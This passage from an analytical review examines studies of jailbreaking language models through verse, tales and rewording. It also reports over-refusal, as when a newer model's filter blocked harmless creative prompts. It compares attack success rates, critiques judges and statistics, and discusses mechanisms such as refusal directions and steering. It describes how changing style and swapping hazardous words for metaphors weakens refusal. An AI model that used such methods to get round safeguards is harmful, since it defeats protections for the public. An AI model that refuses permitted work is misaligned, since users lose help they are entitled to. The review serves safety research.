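| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 70 | 88 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 70 | 94 | 61.5 |

Converted verse was the weakest of the four attacks against all of these models. The models' ranking stayed almost the same from test to test, with Haiku safest and the Llama models least safe, but their failure rates varied more. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, looks fairly robust in one column but fails more than half the time in two others. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for estimating how often a model would fail in general.

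Other researchers have found a similar division between providers using unconverted prompts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak. Google's high rate on styled prompts may therefore be partly because its models are generally less likely to refuse. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they refused or safely answered more than 90% of the plain prompts in the poetry study.

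*Proprietary Problems*, from the networking company Cisco, also found wide differences among commercial models. Within each family of attack strategies, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. On the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, the rate for GPT-5.4 was eleven times as high. The two tests differ in their requests and judges as well as their attacks, but a model can evidently do very well on a general collection of jailbreaks and still fail often on scholarly and literary ones.

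### Do smaller models refuse more?

Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused verse more reliably than larger ones from the same provider. The pattern is clearest in the GPT-5 family, where the attack success rate on the converted prompts was 6.14% for GPT-5, 3.73% for GPT-5 mini and 1.47% for GPT-5 nano. The order was the same on the hand-written poems. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a lower rate than the larger Claude models. The Gemini 2.5 family followed the same order, but its three rates were between 64.77% and 66.73%, so size made little practical difference.

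They call this a "scale paradox" and say that smaller models "consistently" refuse more often, but their own results are mixed. The smaller GPT-OSS model had an unsafe-response rate of 23.26% on converted verse, against 8.94% for the larger one. Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout also did worse than the larger Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, respectively. The paper lists Grok among the families that follow the pattern, but Grok 4 Fast, the lighter model, gave unsafe responses to 45% of the hand-written poems, compared with 35% for Grok 4.

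Model size had no clear effect on how often the tales worked. Bisconti and colleagues give average attack success rates of 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones. GPT-5 mini and nano still resisted the tales slightly better than GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-OSS model still did much worse than the larger one.

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark shows no consistent difference between smaller and larger models. GPT-5.4 mini had a lower rate than GPT-5.4, and Mistral's small model had a lower rate than its large one. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a slightly higher rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of the three Claude models, though it was a generation older than the other two. GPT-5.4 nano is in the paper's list of models but missing from its table of results, where MiniMax M2.7 appears instead.

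An independent test of grammar found a similar effect. *Mood Matters* (2026) compares how 16 models, two sizes from each of eight families, respond when a harmful command is put in another grammatical form. The most effective form raised the success rate for every model, by between 15 and 71 percentage points, on a measure that allows ten attempts. The larger model was more affected in only three of the eight families: Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek.

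Several small models, especially those in the GPT-5 family, refused styled requests more often than larger models in the same family. This does not establish a general rule that small models are safer, and a developer could not use size to predict which model in a new family would resist converted prompts better.

### Newer models

Providers have replaced most of the models in these studies. The results are still evidence that refusal can depend heavily on style, but readers can infer little from them about how often a current product would fail.

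Later models did not always do much better on the same test. On the tales, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a failure rate of 82%, only slightly below the 86% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba's models improved more. On the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, Qwen 3 Max Thinking had a failure rate of 63.8%, while the four models of the later Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series had rates between 29.3% and 41.1%. The comparison does not show what Alibaba did to achieve this, because the models also differ in size and design.

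Comparing a provider's rates across different tests would be misleading. Grok 4 had a rate of 34.40% on converted verse, and the later Grok 4.20 had 77.2% on the benchmark. But the five models that took both tests also did worse on the benchmark, so it is unclear from these two figures whether xAI's models became less safe.

None of the three Icaro Lab studies includes a model released since mid-2026, so the lab's published results cannot show whether the newest models still respond to a change of genre as earlier ones did. Inspect Evals, a UK government library of model tests, has an entry for the benchmark (*AHB*), but it gives no scores.

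*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses how well AI tools help people design interactive stories, found over-refusal in a newer model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four of the benchmark's harmless creative prompts because the company's safety filter wrongly classified them as forbidden requests about cyberattacks. Four prompts are too few to estimate a rate, and these refusals don't show whether the model would answer a harmful request in literary form. But they do show that a low attack success rate is not enough to call a newer model's safeguards better, since a filter that blocks many styled requests, harmful or not, would also produce a low rate.

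Rewording can also make refusal more common by changing what a prompt asks for. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a test in which eight models received requests for help with scientific misconduct, followed by edited versions. When the edit turned a request to do something into a question about whether doing it would be acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. This increase of 36 percentage points is about as large as the effect of verse in the poetry study, but in the opposite direction, so a converter that changes the request could cancel out even an effect of that size.

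## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Literary conversion raised the rate of unsafe responses to 43% in the poetry study, about 5 times the rate for plain requests, and to 56% in the humanities benchmark, 14.5 times the plain rate. Gentler rewording barely changed the average rates. Both results can be correct, because the researchers changed the requests by different amounts and counted different responses as unsafe. The large increases are probably real for the models tested, but the percentages don't measure how often a converted request gets working help.

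### Five wordings of the same request

Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons between the plain wording and its four alternatives. After they corrected for running many tests, only 6 showed a statistically significant change in the unsafe rate, and 5 were decreases. The one increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. Newer models have since replaced all five that the team tested.

The result looks worse if a request counts as a failure when any of its five versions gets an unsafe answer. In the table below, "newly unsafe" is the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely in the plain wording but unsafely in at least one other version. "Newly refused" is the share of harmless prompts that it answered in the plain wording but refused in at least one other version. All figures are percentages.

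| Model | Unsafe, plain wording | Unsafe, worst single wording | Unsafe in any of the five | Newly unsafe | Newly refused (harmless) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

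For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% of the requests failed only in a new wording, but none of the new wordings raised its average because other requests became safe. On average across the models, testing one wording chosen at random revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three revealed 85%. These percentages apply to this set of wordings, and failures in another set might overlap more or less.

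Chance variation in the models' answers seems to explain little of this. In repeated runs of the plain wording, none of the 370 requests produced a new failure, so the rate of chance failures is probably no more than about 1%. But these runs covered only GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, not Gemini 2.5 Pro, where rewording had the largest effect.

Repeating the plain wording also cannot show whether the judge makes more mistakes on other wordings. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, and its mistakes were independent, the four new versions would produce a false "new failure" for about 4% of requests. That would account for most of the 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less than a third of the 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

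To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues had a second model label 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of them and flagged 21 and 19 as unsafe. These figures imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged. Because most responses were safe, two judges flagging at random at those rates would have agreed about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67.

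Agreement with the human annotator was better, with a kappa of 0.86, and it stayed above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language responses. The average rates are still more reliable than the "newly unsafe" column, which depends on individual labels.

The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a published set of safe requests that models sometimes refuse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, rewording caused new refusals of harmless prompts more often than new unsafe answers to harmful ones, so rewording did not simply make these models less likely to refuse. However, the two sets of prompts were not matched. Some of the new refusals could also be due to chance, because only the harmful prompts were run repeatedly.

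### Why the literary tests found much larger effects

The choice of models cannot be the main reason the two studies' results differ, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plain prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unsafe rate of 14.9% in the rewording study and 10.15% in the poetry study. Rewording left the rate at 14.3% or lower, while verse raised it to 66.73%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same contrast.

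Verse changes a request far more than the paraphrases did, since those had to stay fairly close to the original sentence. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied AILuminate prompts that deepseek-r1 had turned into verse, as in the poetry study. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the plain prompts and tended to replace openly hazardous words with metaphors. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effects of genre, length and vocabulary. A long prose version with the same metaphors would help separate these effects, but the poetry study did not include one.

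The analytical task in the humanities benchmark is a further complication. To separate its effect from that of style, Galisai and colleagues would have needed four conditions:

- the plain request alone
- the plain request inside the analytical task
- the restyled request alone
- the restyled request inside the analytical task

Galisai and colleagues report results for only the first and last. The task might account for most of the 52-point increase or for very little of it. They cite research suggesting that structured analytical tasks can make a model more likely to complete the task instead of refusing. Each of their five styles also has its own task, so the tasks might also account for much or little of the variation in success rates between styles, which range from 36.8% to 65.0%.

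Reported success rates may depend as much on how an unsafe response is defined as on the conversion. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of practically useful harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many responses evidently neither refused nor helped much. If any willing engagement had counted as unsafe, translation could have appeared to make the model more dangerous, although it appeared to make it less dangerous by this study's measure. The Icaro definition includes willing engagement, so some of the successes counted under it may be responses of this kind.

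The 256-token limit on responses in the rewording study may also make the gap between the two studies look larger than it is.

### Did the converted prompts still ask for the same thing?

Bisconti and colleagues told the converter not to make requests more harmful, and gave it five of their own hand-written attack poems as models. They say the converter had to follow structural features of those poems as well as turn requests into verse. The 43% figure therefore applies to verse modelled on attack poems, and verse written without such models might succeed less often.

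In checking the results, Galisai and colleagues looked only at the hazard category of each poem. They describe a rule that the harmful goal must stay fixed, but no separate check that the converter followed it.

The published rates still limit how much of the increase intent drift could explain. Suppose that 18% of the poems changed the request, about the same share as Zhou and colleagues found for indirect questions, and that in the worst case all of those poems drew unsafe responses. The other 82% would then have to account for the remaining 25 percentage points of the poems' overall unsafe rate. Their own unsafe rate would be about 30%, still well above the 8% for plain prompts.

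Drift could explain the whole increase only if about 38% of the poems asked for something different from the original prompts and all of those poems drew unsafe responses. This seems unlikely, though nobody has published a drift rate for these poems. Drift towards milder requests would instead lower the measured success rate, and the study would then understate how well faithful poems work.

Zhou and colleagues had rated every version, so they could test the effect of drift. When they left out the versions that had changed the request, the share of requests that failed in at least one wording fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. Drift was not the main cause of the failures in that study, but it may be more common in verse than in translation.

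### How much could the judges' mistakes matter?

A judge can flag safe responses or miss harmful ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on the same 596 responses. One was a purpose-built classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have reported.

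| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The rate was about 45% by the human labels. The three general-purpose judges are much smaller than the ones Icaro Lab used, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their errors can't be used to estimate the error in the poetry study. But they show that unchecked judges can produce almost any success rate from the same responses.

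Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe responses here. If it made errors at the same rates on a set in which only 3% of responses were harmful, it would flag about 18% of them, and multiplying by the precision measured here, 0.835, would only lower that to 15%. A correction calculated from successful attacks could therefore badly overstate the baseline for plain prompts.

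A comparison between plain and converted prompts is less vulnerable to such errors than a single rate is. Let *p* be the true unsafe rate, *s* the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then:

*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the judge marks a fraction *s* of successful attacks and a fraction *f* of failed attacks as successful. If *s* and *f* are the same for plain and converted prompts, the reported increase in success rate is (*s* − *f*) times the true increase. Since *s* − *f* is less than 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, the judge's mistakes make the increase look smaller. They can create a false increase only if *s* or *f* differs between plain and converted prompts.

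The low baselines also show that Icaro Lab's judges cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 8% of the safe responses to plain prompts in the poetry study, or 4% in the humanities benchmark. If conversion had no real effect, the judges must have wrongly flagged about 38% of the safe responses to verse and 54% of those to the benchmark's converted prompts.

#### Judging responses to attacks

Such high rates of false alarms would be surprising but possible, because judges can do much worse on unusual responses than on ordinary ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to direct requests and to four kinds of attack on four open models. They then tested four established judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected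 from guessing. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

They had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label, and left the hard cases. The results therefore do not show that judges are wrong about half of all responses, or how often the first judge missed a harmful one. The responses also came from other kinds of attack, including meaningless suffixes and repeated sampling, so the accuracy figures may not apply to responses to poems.

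If the counts reported by Schwinn and colleagues are right, nearly four in five of the responses that the first judge flagged as harmful were harmless. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. Its statement that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased fits the counts. For one small model, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack sampled many responses, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake, whereas Icaro Lab collected one response per prompt.

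For the humanities benchmark, Galisai and colleagues printed a judging instruction that includes the model's response but not the request, so a judge cannot tell whether the response answers the original question. The instruction also requires judges to label doubtful cases unsafe. Responses to converted prompts are probably doubtful more often than plain refusals are, so this rule may have raised the success rate for converted prompts more than the baseline rate.

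Human review would have caught few of these errors. Galisai and colleagues sent a response to human reviewers if the three judges did not reach a two-to-one majority or flagged it as uncertain. Three judges who each answer safe or unsafe always reach a majority, so only flagged responses could have gone to a person. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues did compare their judges with human labels on 600 responses, but they describe the agreement as "strong" without giving a figure.

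The same laboratory has produced better evidence that verse has a real effect. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,200 plain prompts and 1,200 poems, and report that people validated the labels for all the responses. Verse raised the unsafe rate from 10.44% to 46.92%, an increase similar to the average in the poetry study. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect on that model, although people who apply a broad definition of "unsafe" will still label more responses unsafe than a narrower definition would.

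#### Judges that are also targets

The humanities benchmark has the same overlap of roles as the poetry study. All three of its judges were also targets, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, also converted the prompts.

The poetry results give no clear sign that the judges were lenient towards their own answers. On verse, deepseek-r1 had a slightly lower unsafe rate (67.57%) than DeepSeek's two other models (71.94% and 76.71%), but on plain prompts it had the highest of the three. Another judge, kimi-k2-thinking, had a much lower unsafe rate on verse than Moonshot's other model (39.04% against 64.72%). Either leniency or a real difference in safety might explain that gap. The majority vote limits the effect of leniency, because a lenient judge can change the label on its own answer only when the other two judges disagree. Using judges that were not also targets would remove the doubt with little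 extra effort.

#### Are the poetry figures a lower bound?

Bisconti and colleagues write that their success rates are likely to be a lower bound because model judges are known to label too many responses unsafe and their evaluation was deliberately conservative. But overcounting would make the rates too high, so the argument depends entirely on how conservative the evaluation was. They point out that their baseline for plain prompts is well below the one MLCommons reported for its test, but that could also mean their target models were safer. Their definition of "unsafe" is broad rather than conservative.

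The claim is more convincing when applied to attackers, because they can try again after a refusal. The reported success rates may understate what a persistent attacker could get, while overstating how often a single response contains real help.

### Are the harmful answers any use?

A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still give a vague, incomplete or wrong answer. According to Gao's summary of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, the work found that many jailbreaks with high reported success were "empty", meaning the model did not refuse but provided little real content. The benchmark therefore scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused, although a convincing answer can still be false.

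Two later studies that Schwinn and colleagues cite, by Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), found that a large share of supposed successes were invented or useless in practice, and that judges responded more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) describe a model fooling the judge with a deliberately deceptive answer that sounds harmful. Such an answer would count as a successful attack even though the attacker gained nothing from it.

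Accuracy is hard to test directly because checking instructions for a weapon requires expertise and may itself be dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions that are easy to mark, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They could then attack the models and check whether the answers were correct. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *JailMeter* that these subjects may not represent real malicious requests. The objection is fair, but the method does measure whether a jailbreak makes answers worse, which ordinary judges do not.

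Huang and colleagues compared the scoring rules in seven studies of attacks. Some counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others required a direct reply, a high harmfulness score or a breach of a company's policy. They propose counting only answers that are complete, clear and on topic. Their system breaks a response into parts and judges only those relevant to the original question.

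The researchers removed the obvious refusals from a set of responses, and the grading system matched human labels on 97.27% of the 330 that remained. They also wrote the labelling rule, so the result shows that the system applies their definition well. A complete, relevant set of instructions can still be inaccurate and fail when somebody follows it.

For weapons and cyber-offence, the Icaro rates measure how often models engaged with a request or appeared to help, and may greatly overstate how often somebody could use the answer. False instructions for a cyberattack, for example, may be useless. Accuracy makes less difference for hate, defamation and sexual content, since a hateful or defamatory text, for instance, does harm whether or not it is true.

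### Multiples and percentage points

The same increase can look very different as a multiple and as a difference. In the poetry study, Qwen3 Max went from 2.93% to 55.44%:

55.44 ÷ 2.93 = 18.9 times the baseline
55.44 − 2.93 = 52.5 percentage points

DeepSeek's chat model V3.1 went from 8.81% to 76.71%:

76.71 ÷ 8.81 = 8.7 times the baseline
76.71 − 8.81 = 67.9 percentage points

Verse raised the rate of unsafe responses by a multiple more than twice as large for Qwen as for DeepSeek, but the increase in percentage points was larger for DeepSeek. The percentage-point increase is usually more informative for someone deciding which model to deploy, because it gives the number of extra unsafe responses per hundred prompts. Out of 1,200 prompts, that is about 630 extra unsafe responses for Qwen and 815 for DeepSeek.

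Multiples are also unstable when the baseline is small. Qwen's 2.93% baseline is about 35 unsafe responses. If the judges had flagged ten more responses to plain prompts, the multiple would have fallen from 19 to about 15, while the difference would have changed by less than one point. Multiples can also mislead when the final rate is low. GPT-OSS 120B's unsafe response rate rose from 0.82% to 8.94%, almost 11 times the baseline and a larger multiple than DeepSeek's, but more than nine in ten of its responses to poems were still safe.

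Bisconti and colleagues report different multiples for the same experiment. They write in the abstract that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, but in the introduction that it raised them by up to three times across all providers. Their results by provider include increases of more than seven times for DeepSeek and nearly ten times for Qwen. They also give the Claude models' success rates on the hand-written poems as 45% to 55% in the text, but their results by model range from 10% to 45%. The detailed results are a better guide than the summaries, and quoting both the baseline and the converted rate avoids confusion over the multiples.

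### What can twenty poems show?

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave unsafe responses to 2 of the 20 hand-written poems, a rate of 10%. With so few poems, the rate over many similar ones could be quite different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For an observed rate *p* among *n* responses, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

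[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GPT-5, with *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, this gives 16.4% ± 13.7 points, or about 3% to 30%. GPT-5 nano's 0 failures in 20 give an interval from 0% to 16%. These intervals overlap, so the results do not establish that nano is safer than GPT-5. The results do distinguish both models from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose 20 failures in 20 give an interval from 84% to 100%.

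The overall figure of 62% comes from 25 models answering the same 20 poems, so the 500 responses are not independent. Success rates for individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%. A confidence interval that takes the poem as the unit of analysis runs from about 54% to 70%, nearly twice as wide as one that treats every response as independent.

Even this wider interval is valid only if the poems are a random sample of the poems somebody might write. One caption labels them the "Top 20", which suggests the researchers selected them from a larger set. If they chose the poems that had worked best, 62% overstates how often such poems succeed, and no formula based on the 20 results can correct for that.

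The success rates for converted prompts have much less sampling error. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 7 unsafe responses to 1,200 poems, so the interval runs from 0.3% to 1.2%. But the uncertainty grows again when researchers divide a large set by hazard. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe responses to roughly 45 converted weapons requests in the humanities benchmark, but the interval still extends to about 8%. When one useful answer could do great damage, 45 requests are too few to show that a model is safe.

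## Why does a change of style weaken refusal?

A change of style seems to weaken refusal mainly because models can understand harmful requests in many more styles than their developers have trained them to refuse. Experiments on small open models broadly support this, but their results differ on whether refusal depends more on particular words, on grammar or on the harmful meaning. The experiments require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on the leading closed models.

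### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks in general, which they called mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. A model's initial training includes poems, letters, legal documents and much else, whereas the examples that teach it to refuse are fewer and more alike. If a developer used thousands of plainly worded requests to train a model never to explain how to bake bread, the model would probably still understand a request in verse, but the verse would look little like anything it had learned to refuse.

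Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a harmful request comes as part of a task that the model would normally complete, following the instruction conflicts with refusing, and the model may comply.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on models from early 2023, using 32 harmful requests. When they wrote the requests in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 34%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 was less safe here because it understood more, as mismatched generalisation predicts. To test competing objectives, the researchers reversed the instructions that conflicted with refusal in one attack, and GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 25% to zero.

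They argue that larger models will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers reward in training, and a larger model may gain new abilities faster than its safety training covers them. But they could not inspect the models or the training data, and call their confirmation indirect.

If mismatched generalisation explains why converted prompts weaken refusal, a change of style should be enough by itself, until the text becomes too obscure for the model to follow. Training the model to refuse requests in that style should largely solve the problem. If competing objectives are the cause, an added task should weaken refusal even when the wording is familiar, and more examples of refusal would help less because the reward for completing tasks would remain.

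Verse raised the unsafe rate without an added analytical task, which suggests mismatched generalisation. Bisconti and colleagues give this explanation for the poems and say the tales also involve competing objectives, though they concede that both mechanisms probably operate in both attacks. The humanities benchmark cannot separate the two mechanisms, because Galisai and colleagues added their analytical tasks to create competing objectives.

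Mismatched generalisation can also be made to explain almost any result. The rewordings that Zhou and colleagues tested had little effect on average, perhaps because they stayed close to the examples developers used to train refusal. But nobody can measure how close they were without seeing those examples. Unless researchers measure that distance separately, calling a prompt "far from the safety training" may mean only that the attack worked.

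### Which parts of a poem matter?

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which features of verse cause refusal to fail in Qwen3-14B, the open model that had answered poems unsafely more than four times as often as plain prompts. In 30 pairs of prompts, they changed one poetic device at a time, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to plain prompts that had not. The devices included alliteration, unusual vocabulary, inverted word order, rhyme, metre and imagery. If one device were responsible, removing it should consistently restore refusal and adding it should consistently make refusal fail.

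None of the poetic devices did this. On average, a change altered the safety label for about 16% of prompts, or roughly 5 in 30. Removing rhyme made 5 of the 30 poems safe, and adding it made 7 of the 30 plain prompts unsafe. The 95% Wilson intervals for those two results are about 7% to 34% and 12% to 41%, so the experiment is too small to rank the devices.

Even in the seven cases where adding rhyme broke refusal, rhyme itself was not the cause. The researchers had replaced openly hazardous words to make the lines rhyme. To test the effect of vocabulary directly, they then moved explicit harmful terms from the plain prompts into the poems, which changed the safety labels. Substituting moderately neutral terms had no consistent effect.

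Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that refusal fails because many irregularities accumulate and the words that usually trigger refusal are missing. In one example, the poem still drew an unsafe answer after they removed several poetic devices, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic was left.

The evidence that vocabulary plays a role is better than the evidence that stylistic devices have a cumulative effect. The researchers tested vocabulary directly, but the main text supports accumulation only with individual examples and gives no success rates for prompts with increasing numbers of devices. These examples cannot show whether each added irregularity weakens refusal a little more or whether one particular combination matters.

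The experiment also needed a control, such as an edit that changed the wording but no poetic device. Ordinary rewordings changed some results in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, so some of the 16% may come from editing the prompt at all. Some of the 30 poems may have only barely got past the model's refusal, so almost any edit could have changed their results. Replacing an explicit term can also change what the prompt asks for.

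### What attention patterns can show

The same researchers looked for differences in how the model internally processes poems and plain prompts. When a language model writes a token, which is a word or part of a word, numbers called attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Qwen3-14B calculates these weights in 40 layers, each with 40 parallel units called heads, so even a short response produces a huge number of them.

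Sorokoletova and colleagues reduced the attention weights for each prompt to 72 numbers. They divided the first 50 tokens of the response into three phases, the layers into four groups, and the prompt's tokens into six types: figurative language, harmful content, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation. Each of the 3 × 4 × 6 numbers is the average attention to one type of token, from one group of layers, during one phase.

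They then trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a model to predict some property of the prompt or response, while the model itself stays unchanged. Their main probe used logistic regression, which multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w* and turns the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + ... + *w*₇₂*x*₇₂ + *b*))

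Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the researchers then test the probe on prompts that were not used in training. High accuracy means that the 72 numbers contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

The probe distinguished poems from plain prompts with 98.5% accuracy. Predicting whether the response would be unsafe was much harder. A second probe did this with 67.3% accuracy for plain prompts, and a third with 65.8% accuracy for poems, where always guessing "safe" would have been 53% accurate. More complex classifiers did little or no better.

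Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model fails for some reason other than overlooking the poetic form. That is probably true, but the probe may have achieved its high accuracy by detecting length and layout more than anything literary. The poems were much longer than the plain prompts, and a head's attention weights always add up to the same total, so the average per token tends to fall as a prompt gets longer. Attention to punctuation was also among the strongest clues.

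They also infer that the model processes poems largely independently of detecting harm. The experiment could not test this directly, because every prompt in the main dataset was a harmful request. The probes predicted whether the answer would be unsafe, not whether the model had detected harm in the request. Testing that would require harmless poems as well.

Attention weights are an uncertain guide to what causes a model's output. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who in 2019 constructed very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention still carries useful information if the alternative weights have to be realistic. A weak safety signal in the attention weights also does not rule out a strong one elsewhere in the model, and Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that most of the signal comes from other components.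 They studied only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

A very accurate probe can also mislead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and reached over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same test sets. When they replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the grammar and length the same, the probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of the prompts harmful. When they reworded these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned more about how test-set requests are usually phrased than about harm.

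### Does the model still register the harm?

Refusal could fail because the model no longer registers a restyled request as harmful, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway. To distinguish the two, researchers look for signs of harm and refusal in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each token. They average the hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a direction, *v*. Adding it to a hidden state *h* while the model is running is called steering:

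*h*′ = *h* + *v*

If steering changes the model's behaviour as expected, that is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researcher has intervened in the model's processing.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more complicated structure when it compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the kinds of refusal only partly overlap.

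Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn. To check that the two directions do different things, they asked models whether a prompt could cause harm. When the prompt was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering can therefore push a model towards refusing without changing its assessment of the request.

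In successful jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes or fixed prompt templates, the refusal signal generally fell, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewriting sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself. A detector based on that signal caught at least 91% of the successful suffix attacks on each of three models, but only 42%, 65% and 75% of the persuasive ones.

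Of these three attacks, persuasive rewriting is the most like style conversion, since it also rewrites a request in other ordinary language. Models may therefore fail to detect any harm in some converted prompts, and connecting detection more closely to refusal would not help with those. But Zhao and colleagues did not test verse, and they used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Mood Matters* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that recognition of harm stays intact when a prompt's grammatical form changes. A probe trained on commands separated harmful prompts from related harmless ones with about 70% accuracy, and did about as well on the other grammatical forms, although refusal varied greatly between them. But 70% is modest when guessing would give 50%. The result shows that grammar did not weaken the signal further, but not how clearly the model registered the harm to begin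 with.

The paper's steering experiment is more convincing. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found an internal feature associated with commands. The model had previously answered some harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands, but it refused all of them when this feature was strengthened. Strengthening random features produced refusals only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it had answered, so the effect was stronger for harmful requests.

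Weakening the feature in harmful commands suppressed refusal 23% of the time but produced a harmful answer only 8% of the time. Refusal in this model seems to depend on grammar and harm together. The model reliably refuses harmful requests phrased as statements as well as commands, refusing 98% of the statements.

### Words or meaning?

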